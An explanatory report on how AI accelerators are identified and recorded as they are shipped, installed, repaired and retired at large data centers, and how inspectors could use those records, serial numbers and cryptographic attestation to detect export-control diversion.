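# Inventory, transfer and disposal records for AI accelerators at large data centers

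## What records follow an AI accelerator, and what counts as diversion?

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the heavy parallel arithmetic behind modern AI, together with its memory and the module that carries it. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best-known are designed by the American company NVIDIA. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful kinds, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces and from Chinese companies that want to train frontier AI models. The largest data centers now hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators each. People create records when they ship, install, repair, move and finally scrap or resell each unit. Checking whether a controlled accelerator is still where its seller sent it has to start with those records.

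### From chip to rack

An inventory can count the same hardware at several levels. The lowest level is the chip, a piece of silicon. A packaging company joins it to stacks of fast memory, and the result goes onto a module, a small board with connectors. In many servers, eight modules plug into a larger board called the baseboard. The server's metal case holds the baseboard along with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Servers stack in a rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall.

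NVIDIA sells the GB300 NVL72 as a whole rack, which holds 18 flat servers called compute trays. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four GPUs and two CPUs (ordinary processors) in each tray, for 72 GPUs per rack. A server maker's datasheet, *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), describes the same tray as two "superchips", modules that each carry one CPU and two GPUs, and gives the rack and the tray separate model numbers. A delivery note could therefore truthfully record one rack, 18 trays, 36 superchips or 72 GPUs. The largest layout in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a table of standard configurations, has eight racks containing 144 trays and 576 GPUs. Before comparing two documents, a reader has to check which unit each one counts.

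### From designer to data center

NVIDIA owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, in practice TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the silicon and keeps records by wafer and production lot. A packager then adds the memory and tests the finished part. US export rules treat these companies as separate parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the rules, distinguishes the chip designer, the "front-end fabricator" and the assembly-and-test company in an April notice on foundries' duties (BIS, 2026). Each company can document what it received and passed on, but none normally knows which building the chip will end up in.

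The next buyer is usually a server maker. Lenovo, for example, sells its own version of the GB300 rack. The server maker builds the accelerator into a product with a different name and model number, and its build record may be the only document that ties a particular module to a particular tray and rack. If the server maker does not share that record, everyone further along the chain tracks racks rather than individual modules.

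A distributor or reseller may then buy the rack and resell it, keeping an order, an invoice, a packing list and any statement the customer made about its plans. Freight forwarders and carriers hold the waybills. Shipments can become hard to track even when everyone is honest. When BIS (2012) collected industry comments for a booklet on goods that pass through third countries, one company warned that carriers sometimes split a shipment without telling the exporter or the recipient, which makes it harder for both to track.

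The last handover, from buyer to data center, can involve several companies. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* allows for a customer that owns its machines and keeps them in someone else's commercial data center. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The owner of the hardware will have it in an asset register. A landlord may have little more than a log of deliveries and visitors, and a company that rents computing time may never have seen a serial number. An inspector who asks the wrong company about the hardware can be told, truthfully, that it doesn't know.

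### Export, reexport, transfer and diversion

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* explains that an item of US origin stays subject to the EAR abroad, however many times its owners resell it. Some foreign-made items are also subject to the EAR because their makers relied on US technology. This matters a good deal for accelerators because so many of the chips come from Taiwan. Not every item subject to the EAR needs a license. The requirement depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will use it and for what.

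Four terms describe what can happen to it.

- **Export.** Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, this covers any shipment out of the United States. A server maker in California flies a rack to a data center in Malaysia. If the plane stops in Taipei on the way, the shipment still counts as an export to Malaysia.
- **Reexport.** BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers shipment from one foreign country to another. The Malaysian owner later sells the rack to a buyer in Thailand and sends it there.
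- **In-country transfer.** This is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*. The owner sells the rack to another Malaysian company. The rack need not move an inch.
- **Diversion.** Someone crates up the rack in Malaysia and sends it to Shenzhen without a license.

The 2012 BIS booklet defines unlawful diversion as sending an item "toward an unauthorized end-user for an unauthorized end-use". Read literally, this requires both the user and the use to be unauthorized. This report uses a broader definition, which suits accelerators better. Diversion here means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorization or the law does not allow. Exports, reexports and transfers are routine, but any of them can be a diversion if the authorization is missing or was based on a false statement about the customer.

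### Which accelerators US law controls

The EAR classify goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most relevant paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and cover two tiers of advanced chips. Computers that contain these chips fall under 4A090. Other equipment that contains them keeps its usual number with ".z" added, such as 5A992.z for servers. The same accelerator can therefore leave the packager under one number and the server maker under another, which makes it harder to match documents by code. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies the same warnings to top-tier chips and to the machines built around them.

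As of late 2026, whether a sale needs a license depends on the customer and the place as much as on the chip. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restores older requirements for three lists of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). One of the lists, Country Group D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

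In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still need a license to supply entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China, wherever those entities are located. BIS has loosened other rules. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips of the H200 class (an older NVIDIA GPU) and below to China and Macau to case-by-case review. In July, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there license-free access to advanced computing items. Two identical racks can therefore have different legal positions because one shipped in June and the other in December, or because one buyer has a parent company in Beijing. A record that gives only a model and a quantity is not enough to determine a rack's legal position.

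The November rule also applies to accelerators that stay where they were delivered. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the accelerators will go into a data center that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023, scores close to 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also covers later changes of use. An operator that takes on such a customer a year after delivery may need a license even though no hardware has moved, and a hardware count would not reveal the problem. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable", so it is debatable which existing data centers were compliant.

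### Three sets of records

Sellers hold *shipment records*, which consist of orders, invoices, packing lists and customers' statements about end use. In its 2025 guidance, BIS encourages sellers to record each party's role in the deal, the addresses for delivery and installation, the locations of the customer's headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters, and a list of the items with their ECCNs. It also recommends getting a signed assurance that the customer will follow the EAR and pass the requirements on to later buyers. These are best practices with no legal force of their own. The recommended records do not include serial numbers, so a seller could follow the guidance fully and still be unable to tell one rack from another.

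Facilities hold *asset records*, which show what arrived, where staff installed it, what failed and what left. These are the only records that track an accelerator through its working life. But the operator, whose conduct may be in question, keeps them for its own purposes, such as warranty claims and depreciation.

Governments hold filings, and the main one in the United States is the Electronic Export Information, a form that exporters submit through a customs system. According to BIS's *Part 758*, the Census Bureau uses the form for trade statistics, BIS uses it for export control, and its basic fields include the parties' names and addresses, the ECCN where required, and a customs commodity code. These fields describe a consignment, not the individual units in it. The filing also applies to shipments out of the United States. A rack that a manufacturer assembles in Taiwan and sends straight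 to Malaysia may be fully subject to the EAR but never pass through an American port.

Comparing the sets of records means checking more than totals, which can match even if modules have been swapped. In an invented example, a seller ships eight modules, with serial numbers 101 to 108, to a data center in Malaysia. A year later, an inspector counts the modules and finds eight of the right model.

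| | Seller's record | Found on site |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 8 |
| In both | 101–106 | 101–106 |
| Only in one | 107, 108 | 231, 232 |

The totals match, but modules 107 and 108 are gone, and 231 and 232 are in their place. The operator may have sold the original two to a smuggler and replaced them with second-hand units. Or both may have failed and been replaced by the supplier under warranty, in which case the repair paperwork should show it. An inspector can detect the swap from a serial-level record, which lists each unit by its identifier, but needs other evidence to determine why it happened.

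Counting at too high a level has a similar effect. If someone removes one tray from each of eight GB300 racks, there are still eight racks, but 32 of the 576 accelerators are gone. Company-wide totals can also mislead. An operator with sites in Malaysia and Thailand could truck a rack across the border without changing its total, even though the move is a reexport that may need a license.

### The size of the problem

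These inventories have grown very quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site by power in early November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, stand less than 10 kilometers apart, so accelerators can move by truck between buildings without changing the site total.

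Epoch usually states capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would do the same work, not the number of chips installed. It puts Abilene at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, but the site uses the newer and faster B200 and B300. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 58,300 B300 chips at Meta's Aiken site as 147,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. At that rate, Abilene holds roughly 400,000 accelerators. Calculating from power gives a similar number. A GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, so Abilene's 824 megawatts would feed about 5,800 racks, or 418,000 GPUs. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch derives both power and capacity at Abilene partly from the same cooling equipment. Epoch also reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Applied to chips, that error gives a range of roughly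 290,000 to 570,000. An outside estimate this imprecise can show that a site is very large, but it can't detect a few hundred missing accelerators.

Epoch puts Aiken's capital cost at $4.9 billion, or about $84,000 per accelerator and $6 million per rack of 72. That includes the building, power, cooling and networking, so the accelerator alone costs less, though still tens of thousands of dollars. A loss of 0.1% of the accelerators at Abilene would be about 400, which would fit in six racks.

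Most of the biggest sites are in the United States, where installing an accelerator involves no export, but foreign sites are no longer small. Epoch AI put DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia at about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and Oracle's site at Batam, Indonesia, at about 84,000 in May. Both countries are among the five that BIS singled out in November. Far smaller sites matter too, because BIS told sellers in its 2025 guidance to look harder at any data center able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Ten megawatts can power about 70 GB300 racks, which hold about 5,000 accelerators.

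## How can one accelerator be told from another?

An inspector could spot the swap of modules 107 and 108 only because both lists gave serial numbers. An accelerator can also be identified by a second number that only software can read, by its position inside a server that has its own serial number and, in recent models, by a secret key inside the chip. Identifiers that are easier to read are generally easier to fake. The secret key is by far the hardest to fake, but it cannot be printed on a packing list.

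### The label and the numbers stored on the board

Every NVIDIA GPU has a printed serial number and a bar code, according to a customer guide from NVIDIA (2023), though the position of the sticker varies. On a plug-in card, it is near the metal bracket. To read the sticker on a module in a working server, someone may have to shut the server down and open it. A label also proves little by itself, because anyone can peel it off and print another, as defendants in US smuggling cases have allegedly done.

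Reading a GPU's serial number with software is usually quicker than reading it on the label. Programs can query the GPU through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and technicians can use nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that relies on the same library. A single command lists the serial number of every GPU in a server. The number on the label should match the one stored in the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference manual for the library. If they differ, someone has changed the label, the board or the software's output.

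Each GPU also has a universally unique identifier (UUID), a long string of letters and digits in five parts. NVIDIA describes it as permanent but doesn't print it on the board, so a warehouse clerk can't scan it and an inspector can't read it from a GPU in a box.

Neither serial numbers nor UUIDs are a safe way to count GPUs. NVIDIA warns in the manual for nvidia-smi that a board with several GPUs may have one serial number for all of them. If the two GPUs on each superchip shared a number, a GB300 rack would yield 36 serial numbers for 72 GPUs. Counting UUIDs can give too high a total, because operators can divide one GPU into partitions for different users, and each partition gets its own UUID. Some other numbers in the tool's output look permanent but aren't. The "board ID", for instance, may change when the server restarts.

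The board also keeps a record of its use. NVML can report how many seconds the GPU has run with its driver loaded and, on some models, when it retired faulty areas of memory. If a supplier invoices module 231 as new and the counter shows the equivalent of 9,000 hours, the invoice is probably wrong.

All of these readings are plain text without a digital signature, so an operator can forge them. To make module 231 look like module 107, the operator can run the command, change three digits in the output and email the file to the inspector. It helps if the inspector watches the command run on site, but the operator controls the computer and could have altered its software.

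### The server's serial number

Server makers give each server a serial number, usually marked on the case and stored in a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor the server remotely. NVIDIA's guide includes examples from Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers that list the serial number of each GPU in the server, which links the GPUs to that server. Some controllers can't produce such a list, and some servers have no controller.

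Serial numbers can also be missing or duplicated in the data. The same guide includes sample output from Redfish, a standard interface for querying management controllers, in which the chassis serial number is blank and the baseboard and one of the GPUs share a serial number. These are probably placeholders, but a program that matched records on serial number alone would treat the baseboard and the GPU as one item.

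It is easier to link a GPU to its chassis with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300. A Blackwell GPU can report its chassis serial number, slot, tray and position, according to NVIDIA's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*. A GB300 rack has 18 trays with four positions each, which gives 72 distinct addresses. The switches that connect the GPUs in this kind of rack can also report a chassis serial number, slot and tray, according to NVIDIA's manual, so an inspector can compare the GPU's readings with the switches'.

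The H100 and other older GPUs don't supply these fields, so the operator has to match the lists itself. Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to finding a failed GPU tells staff to look up the GPU's serial number in the server's inventory report, which gives the slot. A UUID would also work, but Dell finds the serial number easier to search for.

An address identifies only a position, and a different module may occupy it next month. To know which module was where and when, someone has to record the module, the server and the date together.

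### A secret key in the chip

Public-key cryptography provides a much stronger identifier. A device holds a private key, which it never reveals, and has a matching public key, which anyone may know. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key would take an impractical amount of computation.

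NVIDIA burns a unique private key into every H100 during production, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security software company Edgeless Systems. The key is stored in fuses, microscopic links in the silicon that the factory can set only once. NVIDIA then issues a signed certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its devices. The H100's generation, Hopper, was the first in which NVIDIA put the root of trust, the hardware these checks rely on, on the chip itself. Older models such as the A100 therefore offer weaker evidence or none.

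A verifier can check a device's key without a list of every public key, because certificates form a chain in which each key signs the certificate for the next. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the chain for BlueField-3, a network card. NVIDIA writes one certificate into protected memory during production. The card creates more each time it starts, and the private key for the last one signs the card's reports. The verifier only has to trust NVIDIA's root key in advance. Other parts of a rack can have keys too, such as NVIDIA's switch trays, where the key is in a separate security chip.

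### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses the key. NVIDIA defines it as cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software. The procedure for a GPU is as follows.

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, or nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The GPU computes measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and configuration. It signs the measurements and the nonce together.
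3. Software on the server collects the signed report and the GPU's certificate through NVML and passes both to the verifier.
4. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root key. It also queries the revocation service in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* to find out whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of them. The status can be good, revoked or unknown.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent. A recording of last month's report would contain the wrong nonce.
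6. The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.

NVIDIA can act as the verifier. Its Remote Attestation Service checks the report and returns a signed result, as Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA describe. Intel's own service can check NVIDIA GPUs locally, but according to Intel, the local verifier still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. An outside inspector therefore can't complete the procedure without NVIDIA's cooperation.

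Some data center operators issue their own certificates to the devices they hold. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware standards, gives two good reasons for doing so. An operator can check equipment from many makers against one root key, and it has some protection if a maker's keys leak. But an inspector who suspects the operator should insist on the maker's certificates, because the operator could certify any device it liked.

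### What a valid response proves

If every check succeeds, a genuine NVIDIA GPU holding that key responded after the verifier sent the nonce. The result also includes a device ID, so 72 results with 72 different IDs come from 72 different GPUs, and one GPU can't produce the results for a whole rack.

The result doesn't show where the GPU is. Someone in Malaysia could receive the nonce, forward it over the internet to a GPU in Shenzhen and send back the signed report, and every check would succeed. According to the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to the service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses through the service. But an IP address can at best locate the computer that sent the request, and the GPU may be somewhere else. Establishing the GPU's location requires an additional measure, such as timing the response or having an inspector in the room.

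The result doesn't show who owns or is using the GPU either. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a result, and none is for a location, owner or user.

Attestation results also have no field for the board serial number, which makes them hard to match to shipping papers. The first version of the format included the UUID, but later versions have only a "universal entity ID". Suppose the inspector in Malaysia runs attestation on all eight modules and gets eight valid results. The inspector needs a list that pairs serial numbers with entity IDs to tell that two of those results came from modules 231 and 232. Editing the output of nvidia-smi won't hide the swap from an inspector who has this list. NVIDIA is well placed to compile it because it issues both the serial numbers and the certificates. An inspector could also build one at delivery by scanning each label and running attestation on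 the same day.

### Attacks on attestation keys

Attestation depends on the keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device made from cheap parts between a server's processor and its memory, observed the encrypted traffic and recovered attestation keys, SC Media reported. The keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors. Two similar, slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

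The attack affects GPUs because of confidential computing, which runs programs so that even the server's owner can't read the data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA extended this protection from the processor to the GPU. Trust in the GPU still rests on the processor, so once the researchers had the processor's keys, they could defeat the GPU checks as well. CyberInsider reported that they impersonated attested GPUs on one company's platform.

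None of these accounts describes anyone extracting the key from a GPU. The GPU's key matters most for an inventory, so a count of distinct, genuine GPUs should remain reliable despite the attack. Evidence that ties a GPU to a particular server is more vulnerable, because an operator with a stolen processor key could forge the server's part of that evidence.

Intel (2025) replied that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. According to CyberInsider, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA had all acknowledged the findings and were reportedly evaluating mitigations, but Intel's statement fits SC Media's account better. Intel's position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, where strangers can't open the case. It is less reassuring for an export inspector, because an operator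 under suspicion can open its own servers.

### How hard each identifier is to fake

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on where each identifier sits and who controls it.

| Identifier | Copy | Swap | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Easy, with a label printer | Easy | Easy |
| Board serial number, read by software | Easy in a report, harder on another board | Hard without moving the board | Easy in a report, harder on the board |
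| UUID | Easy in a report, harder on another GPU | Hard without moving the GPU | Easy in a report, harder on the GPU |
| Server serial number | Easy on the case, harder in the controller | Easy, by keeping the case and changing the contents | Easy on the case, and sometimes blank in software |
| Device key | Very hard | Very hard without moving the chip | Very hard without damaging the chip |

An operator can avoid detection without defeating the device key, by declining to run attestation or by saying that the GPU is broken. An inspector then has to decide how many such excuses to accept.

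### How ordinary work breaks the links

Honest operators also produce mismatches between the register and the hardware. When a technician replaces a failed module, the module's serial number, UUID and key change, but the server's serial number doesn't. A healthy module moved to another server keeps its identifiers, which are now paired with a different server serial number. If nobody records the move, one server appears to be missing a module and the other appears to have an extra one.

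Replacing a baseboard doesn't change the numbers of its eight modules, but it makes any record that lists them under the old baseboard wrong. Occasionally a repair shop might transfer a GPU chip to a new board. The chip would keep its key but take the new board's serial number, so it would have two serial numbers over its life.

Repairs can also make attestation fail. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostic process can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by setting fuses, which avoids having to return the unit. This repair changes the measurements that the verifier checks. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation fails on a GPU that works normally. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists another cause of failure, a missing certificate file, which is fixed by reinstalling the software.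 A failed check is therefore a reason to try again with current software before accusing anyone.

A dead GPU or a boxed spare can't run attestation, and software often can't read its serial number. The label may then be the only identifier available, and it is the easiest one to fake. These are also the units that someone could remove from a building without interrupting anyone's work.

The most common gap in the records may be the link between a module and its server. Suppose a seller's invoice for a GB300 rack gives only the rack's serial number, while the data center's register lists 72 GPUs by UUID. The two documents could describe the same hardware and have no identifier in common. The server maker's build record would connect them, but only for the rack as it left the factory. If technicians replaced three of the 18 trays in the following year, 12 of the 72 GPUs would no longer match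 the build record. Unless someone logged each replacement, an inspector couldn't tell those 12 from GPUs that the operator had swapped in to hide a theft.

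## What does a data center record when accelerators arrive, fail, move and leave?

Operators log most replacements, but rarely all in one place. A warehouse clerk, an accountant and a technician may each record the same server in a different form, usually for reasons unrelated to export control. The invented server in Malaysia arrived with modules 101 to 108, and a year later it held 231 and 232 in place of 107 and 108. Over its life, it would normally leave records like these.

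| Event | Main records | Typical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase order | Buyer, supplier, model, quantity, price, delivery address |
| Delivery | Packing list, receiving scan | Order number, box count, server serial number, date, signature |
| Installation | Acceptance test, asset database entry | Asset tag, serial number, hall, rack, slot, network name, test result |
| Accounting | Fixed-asset register | Owner, cost, date in service, depreciation |
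| Fault | Fault ticket | Network name, error code, time, GPU's position in the server |
| Repair return | Return authorization, waybills | Case number, old and new serial numbers, dates |
| Move | Move ticket or transfer order | Old and new location, date, approver |
| Retirement | Disposal order, buyer's receipt, certificate | Tag, serial number or weight, method, date |

Companies name these fields differently, and few fill in all of them. A unit can disappear from the records at any of these events without causing an obvious error.

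### Arrival

A buyer often issues the purchase order months before delivery, so it lists the model and quantity but no serial numbers. The supplier's packing list adds serial numbers for the servers and sometimes for the modules. Staff scan the boxes at the loading dock. Sunbird's *Asset Lifecycle Management* (2025), a guide to its data center software, describes how a scanner fills in the serial number from the bar code while staff enter the order number, model and storage location. When staff install the server, they attach the company's own asset tag and scan that too. Google says it uses bar codes and asset tags to track all its data center equipment from acquisition to destruction.

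The bar code on the box usually identifies the server, so receiving staff create one entry for a server that contains eight accelerators. Before paying, accountants compare the purchase order, the receiving record and the invoice. This catches wrong quantities but not the wrong individual servers, since an invoice for 100 servers matches a delivery of any 100 servers of that model.

The acceptance test comes next. Reflection AI, a developer of open AI models, runs several clusters with thousands of GPUs. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a server must pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it joins a cluster. The test puts the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them under heavy load. For GB300 clusters, the company also tests whole racks. A test program has to find every GPU in order to load it, so it could easily also save all eight module serial numbers.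 This is probably the easiest time to link modules 101 to 108 to their server.

Acceptance tests also help distinguish hardware that a company installed from hardware it only received. Suppose staff sign for a pallet of servers, and a truck takes the pallet to the port that night. The purchase order, receiving scan and invoice all match, but the servers have no test result, rack position or network name. Spares complicate this check, because honest operators also put some equipment straight into storage.

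### In service

Once a server is running, the operator tracks its location, tag and serial number in an asset database, which staff are supposed to update after every change. Accountants keep a separate fixed-asset register to calculate depreciation. One line in that register may cover a whole purchase, such as 1,250 servers bought in the same quarter, and may stay the same for years. If a server disappears, the register doesn't change until someone writes the server off.

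Software can also build an inventory by querying each server. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) uses a public dataset of the serial numbers, locations and life spans of the GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Researchers extracted the data from inventory runs and failure logs for 2012 to 2019. Titan had 200 cabinets with 96 positions each, or 19,200 positions. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 19,319 Titan GPUs in the cleaned data, so at least 119 must have been replacements. An operator with records this detailed could tell an inspector where each GPU was at a given time.

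Automatic discovery finds only equipment that is switched on and connected. When a server stops responding, the software may mark it as offline and, depending on the settings, eventually drop it from the list. The entry looks the same whether the server's power supply has failed or the server has been shipped elsewhere.

Long absences from normal work are also common. Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, studied a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. Over 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs. Operators often set a suspect server aside by giving it a small job of its own, and one server spent 793 hours (about 33 days) set aside this way. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter policy, which keeps machines with a history of failures out of large training runs even after repair. An inspector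 therefore can't treat a server's absence from normal work as a sign of theft.

Some racks have sensors that record when a server leaves. *Asset management in the data center*, in Mission Critical Magazine, describes a design in which pressing the button that releases a server from its power strip triggers a sensor. The sensor also reads the asset tag of the next server installed. But the tag is on the case, so if someone removed a module from inside and put the same server back, the sensor would not detect that the module was missing.

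Physical audits cover some of these gaps. Maintech, a data center services company, recommends them at least once or twice a year, so a module could be missing for six months or more before anyone looks. How staff handle the results matters even more. Sunbird's software produces an exception report that lists what to change. If a server isn't in its rack, the quickest way to clear the exception is to mark the server as retired, which makes the database match the rack. To preserve the evidence that the server was missing, the operator has to keep a record of each exception, why it was closed and who closed it.

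### How a repair return works

Suppose module 107 begins to produce memory errors. At Reflection AI, a program on every GPU server runs health checks in the background, and if one fails, the server gets no new jobs. Depending on the fault, a second system then tries a reboot or a power cycle, or hands the server over to the vendor. NVIDIA's driver also logs a numeric error code (an XID). Code 79, for example, means the server can no longer detect the GPU.

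Fault logs of this kind typically identify the server by its network name and the GPU by its position, from 0 to 7. A replacement module is logged under the same name and position, so the log does not distinguish it from the module it replaced.

To return the module, the customer opens a support case with NVIDIA and receives a case number linked to its account. NVIDIA starts a return only after an engineer confirms that the support contract covers the unit and that troubleshooting shows it needs replacing. Much of the evidence comes from the customer, and NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023) describes the information a customer must supply so that NVIDIA can reproduce the failure. For its DGX GB200 systems, NVIDIA requires a return number for any component sent back and tells customers to install only the replacement it supplies. US export rules limit which replacement parts a supplier may send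 abroad.

In an advance replacement, NVIDIA sends the new unit first, and the customer must ship the old one within 10 days of the new one's arrival. Until the old unit ships, the site holds two modules for one position. NVIDIA pays for shipping both ways if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export, so the carrier's waybill provides evidence from outside the site. NVIDIA should notice if nothing comes back, but it might not notice a different dead module with a copied label unless someone read the serial number stored on the board.

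If all goes well, the return file pairs 107 with 231 under one case number, which accounts for half of the mismatch the inspector found. The swap is harder to trace if the data center uses NVIDIA's optional service of keeping a spare replaceable unit on site. A technician could take module 231 from the shelf on the day 107 failed, and NVIDIA could later send module 305 to restock the shelf. The return file would then pair 107 with 305 and omit 231, so the inspector would also need the stockroom's record of issuing 231.

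A single GPU fault can also change eight serial numbers in a data center's inventory. In *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's user forum, a customer asks how to replace one bad GPU in a server of eight. The reply describes how NVIDIA replaces an entire GPU tray. The company sends a replacement, a technician installs it, and the old tray goes back by prepaid parcel. Seven working GPUs would leave with the failed one. If the return file gives only the tray's serial number, all eight GPUs will appear to have changed without explanation.

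Data centers keep some faulty parts instead of returning them to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a service that lets customers with DGX A100 and H100 systems keep defective components that might still contain sensitive data. One version covers only solid-state drives, and the other covers every component in the system. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Support Services* still lists media retention for DGX systems.

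This is probably the widest gap in the repair process. The customer receives a working module and keeps the old one, so the site holds one more module than it bought. The old module's record may end with "retained" or "destroyed on site", and nobody outside the company has to confirm either. Even a faulty module has some value to a smuggler, because repair shops in China fix smuggled accelerators. A healthy module passed off as faulty with convincing fake error logs would be worth much more.

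When a repaired server returns to service, Reflection AI makes it pass the acceptance test again, which gives staff another chance to record all eight serial numbers. At Lablup's cluster, software licenses accidentally served as a check on hardware changes. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licenses, and the affected servers couldn't rejoin the pool for hours. Lablup solved the problem with floating licenses, which aren't tied to particular machines. Repairs became easier, but the licenses no longer forced anyone to deal with a hardware change.

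### How many accelerators fail in a year

An inspector needs to know roughly how many swaps are normal. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, reported in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many cases needed repair by the vendor. The BlueLM team reduced its daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%.

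| Fleet | Measured rate | Events per year at 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | About 1,730 |
| Meta, Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | About 1,050 |
| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | About 2,240 |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | 2% to 5% a month | 300 to 750 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 0.1% a day, after improvements | About 460 |

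The last two rows are based on the assumption that the percentages refer to servers. The rows also count different things. An interruption can come from a software bug or a loose cable, and most interruptions don't lead to an accelerator being replaced.

Salpekar and colleagues list causes for 678 interruptions, of which 214 (32%) were faults in the GPU's memory, computing units or other parts. At that rate, the example site would have about 330 GPU faults a year. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of restarting on the same hardware, which resolved 22.7% of failures in one and 73% in the other. If the same shares apply to GPU faults, between 90 and 260 a year would need more than a restart, though sometimes only a reset.

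*SAKURAONE* (2026) provides a rough check. Its 800-GPU system had 21 faults, nine of them related to GPUs, and the vendor had to replace only three parts, including one GPU tray. If one in nine GPU faults led to a new tray, the example site would replace about 37 trays a year, or nearly 300 modules at eight per tray. That ratio depends on a single event, so the agreement with the other estimate may be luck. Titan's hardware is now very old, but its figure is similar: about 22% of its GPUs had at least one of two serious kinds of fault over roughly seven years, or about 3% a year.

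A reasonable working figure is 200 replaced modules a year, or 2% of 10,000, but the real number could be three times higher or lower. Salpekar and colleagues also give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is about 2,900 a year for 10,000 GPUs. If their servers hold eight GPUs each, that is nearly three times the figure in the table. Interruption counts can overstate the number of bad units. Meta traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. Rates also change over time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the rate in one of Meta's research clusters varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

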